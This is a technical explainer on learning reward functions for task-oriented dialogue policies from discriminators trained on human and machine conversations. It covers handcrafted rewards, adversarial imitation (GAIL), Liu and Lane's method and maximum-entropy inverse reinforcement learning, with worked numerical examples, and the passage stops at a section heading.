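# Learning rewards for dialogue policies from a classifier of human and machine conversations

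## What does a dialogue policy do, and why is its reward hard to write?

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with a person to get something done, such as finding a restaurant or booking a hotel. Its dialogue policy picks the system's next move, such as asking a question, naming a restaurant or making the booking. Other components turn the user's words into a structured record and turn the chosen move back into words. Engineers used to write policies by hand, as flow charts. Researchers later began to train them by reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. This reward is hard to write, so some researchers have tried to learn it instead. They train a classifier (a discriminator) to tell human conversations from the system's own, and reward the policy for dialogues that the classifier scores as human. Researchers don't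 yet know whether such a reward captures what the user wants or only how closely the dialogue resembles human conversation.

*Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (Takanobu, Zhu and Huang, 2019) includes an example conversation between a dialogue system and a program that plays the user. Before the first turn, the program samples a user goal, which consists of the constraints it will try to get met and the information it will try to obtain. Here the goal is to find a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre, get its address, and book a table for two on Wednesday at 11:45, along with a train journey that comes later. The system does not see the goal.

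A user looking for a restaurant starts by giving the food, the price and the area. The policy receives these as three dialogue acts, each with a domain, an intent, a slot (an attribute such as food or area) and a value, for instance [restaurant, inform, food, Italian]. A tracker copies the values into the dialogue state and queries a database, which returns three matches. The state now holds the user's latest acts, the system's previous acts, the constraints and requests so far, and the number of matches. Given that state, the policy could name one of the restaurants or ask for another constraint, but it reports that there are three matches. The user asks for an address, which enters the state as an open request, and the policy answers with two acts, a name and an address. The user then gives a day, a time and a party size. The policy now has the details it needs to book, so it books the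 table and passes on the reference number.

The policy picks only "inform, restaurant, address", and the database supplies the value "Regent Street", so the same policy can serve restaurants that were absent from its training data. The policy is usually a small neural network. In *Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2020) encode the state as 392 binary digits and have the network choose among 300 combinations of acts.

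In the notation of reinforcement learning, the policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. After each action $a_t$ the learner receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state. Training aims to maximise the expected return, the sum of rewards from the present turn onwards,

$$R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Liu and Lane (2018), in *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, set it to 0.95, so a point that arrives ten turns from now is worth about 0.6 of a point today. The algorithm runs many dialogues and makes actions more probable when high returns follow them. Nothing in this procedure refers to the user except through $r$.

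### The reward that designers usually write

The common handcrafted reward subtracts 1 point at every turn to encourage short dialogues. At the end, it adds $2L$ points if the dialogue succeeded and subtracts $L$ if it failed, where $L$ is the maximum number of turns. Takanobu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both set $L$ to 40, so success adds 80 points and failure subtracts 40. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) uses an older variant that gives 20 points for success, 0 for failure, and −1 per turn. Without discounting, the totals are as follows.

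| Dialogue | 80 for success, −40 for failure | 20 for success, 0 for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Success in 7 turns | 73 | 13 |
| Success in 25 turns | 55 | −5 |
| Failure after 3 turns | −43 | −3 |
| Failure after 30 turns | −70 | −30 |

The older variant ranks a quick failure above a slow success. The newer one never does, since even a success at the 40-turn limit earns 40. The two also weigh the user's time very differently. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and takes $N$ turns, its expected total is $120p - 40 - N$ under the newer reward and $20p - N$ under the older. An extra turn therefore raises the expected total only if it increases the chance of success by more than about 0.8 percentage points under the newer reward, or 5 under the older. It's not clear that either weighting reflects anything about users. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues also used 20 for success and −1 per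 turn in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, and called their reward function "arbitrary".

A more serious defect is that judging whether a dialogue succeeded requires knowing the user's goal, and real users do not provide a list of constraints and requests beforehand. Even when researchers assign the goal, checking against it can give the wrong answer. Su and colleagues show a dialogue in which the task was to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The system offered a suitable place, and the user asked for the phone number, got it, and said goodbye. The dialogue failed the objective check because the address never came up, but the user rated it a success.

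The reward could instead come from user ratings, but real users are often unwilling to stay on the line to give them, and paid users rate carelessly. One workaround is to keep only the dialogues where the rating and the objective check agree. Su and colleagues needed about 700 dialogues to get 500 usable ones this way, and the check still requires knowing the user's goal.

Knowing the goal does not make the reward easy to write either. Liu and Lane tried to approximate success with a reward that gave a point for each constraint the system had identified correctly and, if all were correct, a point for each request it had handled. After 6,000 simulated dialogues, this reward had improved the success rate by 4.2% over the starting policy, far less than a reward that gave 1 for success and 0 for failure.

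The handcrafted reward also gives useful feedback too late. Li and colleagues point out that every action gets the same −1 until the dialogue ends. In the restaurant conversation above, the policy would lose one point at the first turn whether it reported three matches or said something absurd. That choice would affect only the final score, which also depends on every other choice, so the algorithm needs a great many dialogues to work out which actions helped. Schatzmann and colleagues started from a random policy and needed roughly 25,000 simulated dialogues before performance levelled off, in a system that only recommended venues in a fictitious town.

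Finally, a penalty on every turn can make dialogues too short. Takanobu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a cheap five-star hotel when none exists. Booking a three-star hotel immediately would save turns, but the user, once told there is no match, prefers a four-star one with parking. As experimental evidence, they cite a policy trained with GP-MBCM, a method that splits the policy by domain. It packed many acts into each turn and finished in 2.99 turns on average, but succeeded in only 28.9% of dialogues.

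This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the reward ranks the short-dialogue policy below a more successful one. With the same reward, PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) produced dialogues of 9.83 turns and 59.1% success. The formula above gives this policy about +21 points and the short-dialogue policy about −8. The problem is probably in the learning. An untrained policy almost always fails, and it gets −43 for failing after three turns but −70 for failing after thirty, so the first thing it can learn is to finish early. The short dialogues would then result largely from the success bonus coming late and rarely.

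### Corpora, simulated users and scores

Two collections of dialogues supply most of the data for research on learned rewards. The smaller is DSTC2, the dataset from the challenge described in *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014). Paid callers phoned a restaurant information system with an assigned goal. *Regularized Neural User Model for Goal Oriented Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2017) gives an example in which the caller has to find international food in the north of town and get the address and phone number. Callers could constrain the food (91 values), the area (5) and the price range (3). The corpus has 1,612 dialogues for training, 506 for development and 1,117 for testing. In around 40% of them, the caller's constraints changed during the call, often because no restaurant matched the first request.

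A machine played the agent in all of these calls, and the training portion comes entirely from two systems with handwritten policies. DSTC2 therefore has human users but no human agents, which is a problem for any method that treats it as a record of how people do the agent's job. The machine also affected how the users spoke, since callers quickly adapted their language to how little the system understood, according to *Neural Belief Tracker* (2016).

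Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) collected *MultiWOZ*, the larger corpus, using the Wizard-of-Oz set-up, in which a person plays the part of the machine. One crowd worker acted as a tourist in Cambridge with an assigned goal, and another acted as a clerk with a search form for the database. The corpus has 10,438 dialogues across seven domains (restaurants, hotels, attractions, taxis, trains, hospitals and police), and 7,032 of them span more than one domain. Some goals start with a request that no database entry can satisfy and then give a fallback.

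Crowd workers also labelled the acts. *Do you follow me?* (2022), a survey of state tracking, lists inconsistent and mistaken annotation as a major problem with the corpus. A later version, 2.1, corrected many of the errors by hand, as *Where is the context?* (2020) notes. A reward learned from the labelled acts will reflect any errors that remain. It will also reflect the behaviour of workers who were following instructions to act as tourists and weren't actually looking for somewhere to eat.

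A fixed corpus can't reply when a new policy makes a move that no clerk made, so training needs a user simulator. Schatzmann and colleagues' agenda-based simulator runs on rules. It represents the user's goal as a pair $G = (C, R)$ of constraints and requests. In their example, the constraints are a bar, beer and a central location, and the requests are the name, address and phone number. The simulator turns each constraint into an "inform" act and each request into a "request" act, stacks them with a "bye" at the bottom, and takes one or more acts off the top at each turn. System moves push new acts onto the stack, so when the system suggests a wine bar, "no, beer" goes on top. Forty people tested a policy trained only against this simulator and completed 145 of 160 tasks (90.6%), which suggests that simulated training can carry over to real users, at least in a small domain.

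Neural simulators instead learn the user's replies from a corpus. Liu and Lane trained one on DSTC2. Takanobu and colleagues used two simulators, an agenda-based one and a neural one called VHUS. Both begin by sampling a goal, but PPO with the handcrafted reward succeeded in 59.1% of dialogues with the agenda-based simulator and only 18.3% with VHUS. Takanobu and colleagues attributed the lower rate to VHUS often giving unreasonable replies. Success rates in this literature depend on the simulator as well as the policy, so comparisons across simulators mean little.

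Takanobu and colleagues use three scores, all of which require the goal:

- Inform F1 concerns the requested information. Recall is the share of requested items that the system supplied, precision is the share of supplied items that the user had requested, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. If the user wanted an address and the system recited the address, phone number, postcode and price, recall is 1, precision is 0.25 and F1 is 0.4.
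- Match rate concerns bookings. Each domain scores by whether the booked restaurant, hotel or train meets the constraints, with 0 if the system failed to book, and the dialogue's score is the average over domains.
- Task success is 1 if recall and match rate are both 1, and otherwise 0. Precision plays no part, so reciting everything costs nothing here.

(The MultiWOZ paper has its own "Inform" and "Success" rates. They measure whether the system offered a suitable entity and then answered the questions about it, and they are not interchangeable with these.)

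When Takanobu and colleagues applied their metrics to the human conversations in the MultiWOZ test set, the clerks got a match rate of 95.29% but a task success of only 75.0%, even though Budzianowski and colleagues had included only fully successful dialogues in that set. The proposed explanation is that users forgot to ask for everything on their list, as in the English restaurant example. At least part of the 25% failure rate therefore probably comes from the measure and the labels rather than from poor service by the clerks.

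### Human dialogues as a source of reward

Designers who cannot define a good dialogue may still be able to provide examples. Liu and Lane propose a reward that rises as the system's conversation becomes more like the way a human agent completes the task. Takanobu and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behaviour of someone assumed to be pursuing it. Once trained, both kinds of reward can score a dialogue without the user's goal, and Takanobu and colleagues' can score every turn.

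Such a reward can be interpreted in two ways. One interpretation is that clerks act as they do because it serves the customer, so a function that explains their choices reflects some of what users want and should still be a useful guide in conversations that no clerk ever had. This requires the clerks to be good at their job, and Su and colleagues saw no reason to assume that a human wizard acts optimally, especially when speech recognition is poor. The other interpretation is that the function has learned what conversations between tourists and clerks look like, such as how long they run, which acts follow which, and how many acts come in one turn, all of which a policy could match while still booking the wrong hotel.

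The human clerks' recall was 86.75% and their precision 54.43%, so by this measure nearly half of the information they supplied had not been requested. Forgetful users may account for the missing recall, but the low precision looks more like clerks volunteering details. Perhaps they did so because a tourist who asks for an address usually wants the postcode as well, in which case a reward for volunteering it reflects a real preference. Or perhaps the postcode was just on the clerk's screen. The dialogue acts are identical either way, so a classifier trained only on those acts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

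## How does a classifier of human and machine dialogues become a reward?

The method comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two neural networks against each other. A generator produced images, and a discriminator estimated the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. In the dialogue version, the policy replaces the generator and human conversations replace the training images. The discriminator's input $x$ can be a whole dialogue or a single state paired with the action that followed it.

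The discriminator outputs a number $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is human. Training adjusts the network to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{human}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{machine}}[\log(1 - D(x))].$$

The left-hand term grows as $D$ approaches 1 on human examples, and the right-hand term grows as $D$ approaches 0 on machine examples. (Logarithms here are natural.)

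Goodfellow and colleagues worked out what the best possible discriminator would output. Suppose $x$ occurs with probability $p_{\text{human}}$ in human dialogues and $p_{\text{machine}}$ in the policy's own. It then contributes $p_{\text{human}} \log D + p_{\text{machine}} \log(1-D)$ to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(x)}{p_{\text{human}}(x) + p_{\text{machine}}(x)}.$$

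The optimal score therefore depends only on the ratio of two frequencies, which is why *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) treats the discriminator as a density ratio. A move that clerks make twice as often as the policy does scores 2/3, and a move that both make equally often scores 1/2, whether or not it helps the user find a restaurant. The formula holds only when training uses equal numbers of human and machine examples. With twice as many machine examples, the equally common move would score 1/3.

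### Turning the score into a reward

In one example state, the system has just named a suitable restaurant. Human clerks give the phone number next 80% of the time and offer a booking 20% of the time, while the policy does each half the time. The optimal discriminator assigns 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 to giving the phone number and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286 to offering a booking.

The simplest reward is $D$ itself. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used it to train a generator of poems, speeches and music, and *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) used it for open-ended chat. Other methods take logarithms, partly because $D$ is a weak signal early in training, when the discriminator easily recognizes nearly all of the policy's actions as machine-generated. If one action scores 0.01 and another 0.001, their scores differ by only 0.009, but the logarithms differ by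 2.3. The common choices are $\log D$, $-\log(1-D)$, and their sum, the log-odds, which equals $\log(p_{\text{human}}/p_{\text{machine}})$ when the discriminator is optimal.

| Reward | Phone number | Booking | Either action, once the policy matches the clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.5 |
| $\log D$ | −0.49 | −1.25 | −0.69 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0 |

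All four reward the phone number more than the booking, so the policy gives the phone number more often. Once it does so 80% of the time and the discriminator has adapted, the log-odds are log(0.8/0.8) = 0 for the phone number and log(0.2/0.2) = 0 for the booking. If the policy gives the phone number 95% of the time, the log-odds become −0.17 for the phone number and 1.39 for the booking, which pushes the policy back toward 80%.

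The correction works only if the discriminator is updated as the policy changes. With the original scores frozen, the phone number would always get a reward of 0.47 and the booking a reward of -0.92, so the best policy would never offer a booking. This is a small example of mode collapse, in which a policy settles on a few actions and ignores other appropriate ones. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a generator can collapse similarly if it trains for too long without an update to the discriminator. They alternate between training the two networks, but don't train the discriminator to completion at each step because that would be slow and overfit a finite dataset.

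An adversarial reward therefore changes with the policy, unlike a handcrafted one. A successful booking earns 80 points however often the policy makes one, but the log-odds of an action fall as the policy uses it more, since they measure whether the policy uses the action less than the clerks do. When training has fully succeeded, every action gets the same reward. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that a discriminator trained to optimality returns 0.5 for both the expert and the imitator. The final discriminator is then useless for judging a new policy, though the policy it helped train may be good.

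Matching frequencies can also serve users worse than always choosing the most common action. Suppose the clerks used information that the dialogue state omits to give each user what that user wanted. A policy that reproduces the 80/20 split without this information would satisfy 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of users. A policy that always gave the phone number would satisfy 80%, but the discriminator would penalise it.

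### Why dialogue needs policy gradients

An image generator doesn't need reinforcement learning. The discriminator is a differentiable function of the pixels, and the pixels are a differentiable function of the generator's parameters, so we can use the chain rule to calculate how to change each parameter to raise $D$. Yu and colleagues explain that this fails for words because the gradient specifies a slight change to the output, and there is usually no word that corresponds to a slightly changed word. Dialogue acts such as "offer a booking" are also discrete, so they have the same problem. The rest of the conversation also depends on the user's replies, and the algorithm can't differentiate through a person.

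Policy-gradient methods avoid both difficulties by treating $D$ as a reward and using only its value. The standard version, REINFORCE, samples actions from the policy and follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\, R\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $R$ is the return that followed the action. Each sampled action becomes more probable in proportion to its return. In the phone-number example, let a single parameter $\theta$ set the probability $p$ of giving the number through the logistic function. The gradient of the expected reward, with the discriminator held fixed, is then $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two rewards. At the start this is 0.25 × 1.39 = 0.35 with the log-odds reward, and it shrinks to zero as $p$ reaches 0.8.

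*Rethinking Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2020) replaces the hard choice of an act with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-Softmax, so that the chain rule still applies and the discriminator's gradient can reach the policy. Most work on learned dialogue rewards uses reinforcement learning instead.

Another difficulty is that a discriminator of whole sequences can't score partial ones. Yu and colleagues completed each partial sequence many times and averaged the scores of the completions. This takes little compute when the generator produces the whole sequence by itself, but in a dialogue every completion would require another conversation with the user or the simulator.

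### Matching how often humans visit each state

A policy's actions also determine which states it reaches. Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to copy clerks, ignores this and trains the policy by supervised learning to predict the clerk's action in each recorded state. One mistake can lead to a state that no clerk ever reached, where the policy has had no training and is likely to make another mistake.

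Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, address this with a method now known as GAIL. It compares the policy with the expert through their occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a|s) \sum_{t} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

that is, how often the policy reaches state $s$, with later visits counting for less, multiplied by how often it then takes action $a$. Dividing $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ by its total over all actions in the state gives back $\pi(a|s)$, so a policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure must also choose actions as the expert does in the states that the expert visits.

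If the policy in the example reaches the phone-number state only half as often as the clerks do, the ratio of human to machine frequency doubles for both actions, which adds log 2 = 0.69 to each log-odds. The reward is now 1.16 for the phone number and −0.22 for the booking. Since returns include later rewards, they also rise for the earlier moves that lead to this state, an effect that behavioural cloning lacks.

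Each round of GAIL runs the current policy, updates the discriminator to separate the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's, and then updates the policy to earn a higher reward. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round and minimise a cost. In the notation used here, their reward is $-\log(1-D)$.) With an optimal discriminator, the procedure minimises

$$D_{\text{JS}}(\rho_\pi, \rho_{\text{human}}) - \lambda H(\pi).$$

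$D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is zero only when they are identical. $H$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to entropy. Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero in nearly all their experiments. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still states the method in this form.

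Ho and Ermon derived this objective from inverse reinforcement learning. The usual approach first finds a cost function under which the expert beats every other policy, then trains a policy to minimise that cost. They proved that the two stages together amount to matching the policy's occupancy measure to the expert's. How closely the two must match depends on which cost functions the first stage allows. With no restriction, the match must be exact, which is impractical because a finite set of dialogues omits most state-action pairs and the policy would have to avoid all of them. GAIL restricts the cost functions in a way that produces the Jensen–Shannon objective, which tolerates some difference.

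The reward is less well founded than the proof makes it seem. Ho and Ermon wanted a policy and deliberately skipped recovering the expert's cost function. For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully classify GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning.

GAIL did very well in Ho and Ermon's own tests on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid figure move, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. But the experts were policies that Ho and Ermon had trained on each task's true cost function, so copying them closely was bound to serve the goal. A dialogue policy that copies a human clerk serves the user only as far as the clerk did.

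### Rewards that lengthen or shorten a dialogue

The four rewards in the table rank the two actions the same way, but they can produce different behaviour once the algorithm adds them up over many turns. Each extra turn raises the total under $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, and lowers it under $\log D$, which is always negative.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three states. The expert goes from the start to a midpoint and then to the goal. An imitator goes to the midpoint, returns to the start, and goes to the midpoint again before reaching the goal. Similarly, a dialogue system might ask for the area, discard the answer and ask again. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$ and a discriminator that is optimal against this imitator, each step to the midpoint earns 0.69, the step to the goal earns 1.10, and the step back earns 0 because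 the expert never takes it. The imitator therefore earns 2.48 in total, more than the expert's 1.79. Discounting narrows the gap a little but doesn't close it at ordinary values of $\gamma$.

The effect can be large enough to mislead researchers about what their algorithm has learned. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated robotics tasks. In five of them, an episode ended early if the robot fell over or dropped what it was holding, so longer episodes went with better behaviour. The always-positive reward did much better than the others on these tasks, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers added a special "finished" state for the discriminator to score, as Kostrikov and colleagues had proposed. Much of the advantage had therefore probably come from the bonus for keeping the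 episode going and not from imitation. The same bonus would do harm in a restaurant system, where a long dialogue is usually a bad sign.

The log-odds can be positive or negative, and *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) concludes that rewards of this kind avoid both biases. Kostrikov and colleagues are less optimistic. An untrained policy is easy to tell from an expert, so its log-odds are mostly negative at first, and it can reduce its total penalty by ending the episode early. A per-turn penalty in a handcrafted reward gives the same incentive to a policy that almost always fails.

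Even with the "finished" state, the best reward depended on the source of the demonstrations. The log-odds worked best with demonstrations from another algorithm, and $-\log(1-D)$ worked best with demonstrations from people. Orsini and colleagues concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones. None of their tasks involved language, but this conclusion seems relevant to dialogue research, where simulated users generate much of the data.

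### One score for the whole dialogue

Liu and Lane avoided the problem of accumulating rewards by scoring each dialogue once, at the end. *Adversarial Advantage Actor-Critic Model for Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2017) had earlier used a discriminator alongside a reward for completing the task. Liu and Lane made the discriminator the only source of reward, so the agent could keep learning without access to the user's goal.

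Their agent finds restaurants and works with dialogue acts, not sentences. At each turn, an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory through a sequence, takes in the user's latest act and the agent's previous output. One part of the network, the tracker, uses this memory to estimate the probability of each possible value for the food, area and price range. A policy network takes the memory, these estimates and a summary of how many restaurants match, and outputs a probability for each possible act. The acts leave out values such as "Italian", which the tracker's estimates supply.

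The discriminator is a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the dialogue forwards and backwards. At every turn it takes in the user's act, the summary of database results and the agent's output, and produces a list of numbers. Liu and Lane tried four ways of combining these lists into a description of the whole dialogue and got the best results from max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each position across all turns. A logistic function turns the description into a single score, $D(d)$ for dialogue $d$.

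A dialogue of $K$ turns earns nothing until turn $K$, when it earns $D(d)$. The return at turn $k$ is therefore

$$R_k = \gamma^{K-k} D(d) - V(s_k),$$

where $V(s_k)$ is a learned estimate of the return to expect from that state. Subtracting it reduces noise, because an action then gains probability only if the dialogue went better than expected. With $\gamma$ at 0.95 and a score of 0.6, the last turn of an eight-turn dialogue gets 0.6 and the first gets 0.42, before the subtraction. A good act and a bad act in neighbouring turns get almost the same credit. This reward removes the need to know the user's goal during reinforcement learning, but it is still as late and as uninformative about individual turns as the success bonus in a handcrafted reward.

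Training went as follows:

1. Train the agent by supervised learning to reproduce the agent's acts and the slot values in the DSTC2 restaurant calls.
2. Run this agent against a user simulator that also learned from DSTC2, and add the resulting dialogues to the real ones.
3. From this pool, draw 500 successful dialogues as positive examples and 500 random dialogues as negative examples, and train the discriminator to separate them.
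4. Run a batch of 25 new dialogues with the simulator, stopping any that reach 20 turns. Score them with the discriminator and update the agent by REINFORCE.
5. Update the discriminator, with successful dialogues from step 3 as positive examples and the 25 new dialogues as negative ones.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5.

After 6,000 dialogues with the classifier's reward, Liu and Lane's agent had a success rate 7.4% higher than after supervised learning alone. With their hand-designed reward, the gain was 4.2%. An agent rewarded for the true outcome did better than both, and they treated its performance as an upper bound.

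The adversarial agent's lead over the agent with the designed reward is modest. If the reported gains are in percentage points, the lead is 3.2 points. Each success rate is an average over 1,000 simulated dialogues, so sampling alone gives it a standard error of up to 1.6 points, and the difference between two such rates can have a standard error of up to 2.2. The adversarial agent's performance also varied more during training, which Liu and Lane attribute to the discriminator changing while the agent learns from it. The agent was trained and tested with the same simulator, so the result doesn't show how well it would do with people.

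### What the labels taught the discriminator

Liu and Lane intended their reward to measure how human-like a dialogue is, but they also describe its output as the probability that the dialogue succeeded, which could be a very different quantity. *Guided Dialog Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop* (2020) describes the discriminator simply as marking whether a dialogue was successful, and the labels in step 3 mostly support that description.

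A simulated dialogue counted as successful only if the tracker's final values matched the user's constraints and every request was fulfilled. Checking this requires the user's goal, which the simulator has. Liu and Lane pooled real and simulated dialogues and drew both the positive and the negative examples from that pool. At this stage, the discriminator was therefore learning to tell successful dialogues from a random mixture of successes and failures, rather than humans from machines.

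Suppose a share $q$ of the pool succeeded, and the discriminator can detect success perfectly and nothing else. Successful dialogues make up all of the positive examples and a share $q$ of the negative ones, so the formula for the optimal discriminator gives them a score of $1/(1+q)$. Failures never appear among the positives, so they score 0. If half the pool succeeded, successful dialogues would score 0.67 and failures 0.

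The trained discriminator was a much weaker detector of success than this. On 1,000 simulated dialogues, it told success from failure with an accuracy of 0.706, and gave successful dialogues an average score of 0.588 and failed ones 0.272. The gap is about 0.32, compared with 1 under the true outcome, but Liu and Lane normalised all the rewards, so its size matters less than the discriminator's errors. Random errors mostly average out over thousands of dialogues, but systematic ones don't, because a policy can learn to produce whatever type of failure the discriminator scores highly.

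The method also needed a fair number of labelled successes. With 100 positive examples, the discriminator's rewards were no use for learning a good policy, and with 250 the success rate showed no clear improvement. Larger sets, up to 1,000, made a better policy more likely. Positive examples are scarce, even though DSTC2 has more than 1,000 training calls, because resembling the corpus isn't enough and a person, or a program with access to the goal, has to pick out the successes. Doing this once rather than after every new dialogue saves effort, but it still requires knowing what users wanted.

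The word "human" fits the positive examples poorly, since the agents in the DSTC2 calls were programs, and a learned agent and a simulator produced the rest of the pool. A policy that perfectly matched the unfiltered calls would behave like those programs, including their failures. Selecting for success probably gave the agent a better target. The 7.4% improvement is therefore evidence that a few hundred examples of success can train a useful reward. It provides very little evidence about human-likeness, and learning more would require repeating the experiment with positive examples chosen regardless of whether they succeeded.

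### When a good dialogue looks unfamiliar

The labels change meaning once reinforcement learning begins. In step 5, every new dialogue by the agent is a negative example, even if it gave the user everything they asked for. This need not by itself stop the reward from favouring success. If an idealised discriminator detects only success, and the agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its dialogues, a success scores $1/(1+p)$ and a failure scores 0. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time gets 0.63 for a success, and one that always succeeds gets 0.5, which is still better than the score for a failure.

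A real discriminator's input includes much more than whether the dialogue succeeded, though. Suppose the agent succeeds in 80% of its dialogues. In half of these successes, it confirms each constraint before recommending a restaurant, as in all the stored positive examples. In the other half, it recommends one immediately. The optimal discriminator gives the first kind of success a score of 1/(1 + 0.4) = 0.71. It gives the second kind 0/(0 + 0.4) = 0, the same as a failure, so the agent learns to stop recommending restaurants immediately even though doing so worked.

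Liu and Lane call this problem covariate shift, meaning that the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Many of their positive examples came from the agent before reinforcement learning. As the agent changes, its dialogues may be just as good but look different, and the discriminator gives them low scores. This matters more as the agent gets better at finding new ways to help.

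To fix this, they assume that users occasionally report that a conversation went well, and they add those dialogues to the positive examples. The idea comes from DAgger, an imitation method in which an expert says what to do in the situations the learner gets into, though here the user only approves a finished dialogue and doesn't suggest a better move. Suppose that, after some feedback, a tenth of the positive examples follow the new route. Its score rises from 0 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, so it now scores higher than a failed dialogue. The familiar route still gets 0.69, and the reward keeps pulling the agent towards a mixture of one new-route dialogue for every nine familiar ones, even if users prefer the new route.

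Liu and Lane tested the repair with positive feedback in 10% and 20% of interactions, and both versions had higher success rates than the agent without feedback. Over 6,000 dialogues, those rates would add about 600 or 1,200 approved dialogues to a set that began with 500. The improvement came from giving the discriminator more information about which dialogues had succeeded, though the method was meant to work without that information. Liu and Lane didn't test an agent that received the same feedback directly as its reward, so it isn't clear how much the discriminator contributed to the improvement.

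## How does adversarial inverse reinforcement learning score each turn?

Guided Dialog Policy Learning (GDPL), which Takanobu and colleagues developed on MultiWOZ, comes closer to rewarding human-likeness than Liu and Lane's method. It draws its positive examples at random from conversations with human clerks, including conversations that failed. It also scores every turn, not just the finished dialogue. The scores come from a reward estimator, a neural network that takes a dialogue state and an action and outputs a real number. Training raises this number for the clerks' actions and lowers it for the policy's.

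### Fitting a reward to human dialogues

GDPL builds on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. Two clerks who get the same request may handle it differently, so a theory in which people always pick the best dialogue can't explain a real corpus. The maximum-entropy method assumes only that people pick better dialogues more often:

$$p_\omega(\tau) = \frac{e^{R_\omega(\tau)}}{Z_\omega}, \qquad Z_\omega = \sum_{\tau} e^{R_\omega(\tau)}.$$

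Here $\tau$ is a whole dialogue, $R_\omega(\tau)$ is its total discounted reward, and $\omega$ stands for the parameters of the reward function. The partition function $Z_\omega$ sums over every possible dialogue so that the probabilities add up to 1. If only three dialogues were possible, with total rewards of 2, 1 and 0, then $Z$ would be 7.39 + 2.72 + 1 = 11.11 and the probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Each extra point of reward makes a dialogue about 2.7 times as likely. (The version in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) also multiplies by the probability of what happens in response to each action, which in a dialogue means the user's replies.)

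In practice we know what people did and want to find the reward, so training adjusts $\omega$ to make the recorded dialogues as probable as possible. The gradient of their log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{human}}[\nabla_\omega R_\omega(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\omega}[\nabla_\omega R_\omega(\tau)].$$

The first term raises the reward of the dialogues people had, and the second lowers the reward of the dialogues that the current reward function predicts they would have. The second term takes a lot of computation because making that prediction requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, and the answer changes whenever $\omega$ does.

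This amount of computation held back early work on dialogue. *Learning the Reward Model of Dialogue POMDPs* (Boularias, Chinaei and Chaib-Draa, 2010) inferred a reward from conversations in which a person chose the system's actions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Conversational Agents in a Virtual Environment* (Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara, 2014) used a game in which the player explores a factory and asks its staff how to build a joystick. Seven people played the staff in 1,250 recorded dialogues. The reward was a list with one number for each dialogue state. The algorithm changed a number, worked out the best policy for the new list, and kept or rejected the change depending largely on how well the new list explained the experts' choices.

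For a dialogue with 32 states, 2,000 of these steps took three minutes. For one with 432 states, 1,000 steps took almost seven days, and the resulting policy still disagreed with 85% of the experts' recorded choices. Rewarding each state in proportion to how often it appeared in the recordings did slightly better, with 80% disagreement. Takanobu and colleagues describe both early methods as linear programming that scales badly. Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara used random sampling instead, but their method does scale badly. MultiWOZ is also far larger than the factory game. *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?* (Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of possible state-action combinations at about $2^{700}$, which rules out a list with an entry for each state.

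### From whole dialogues to single turns

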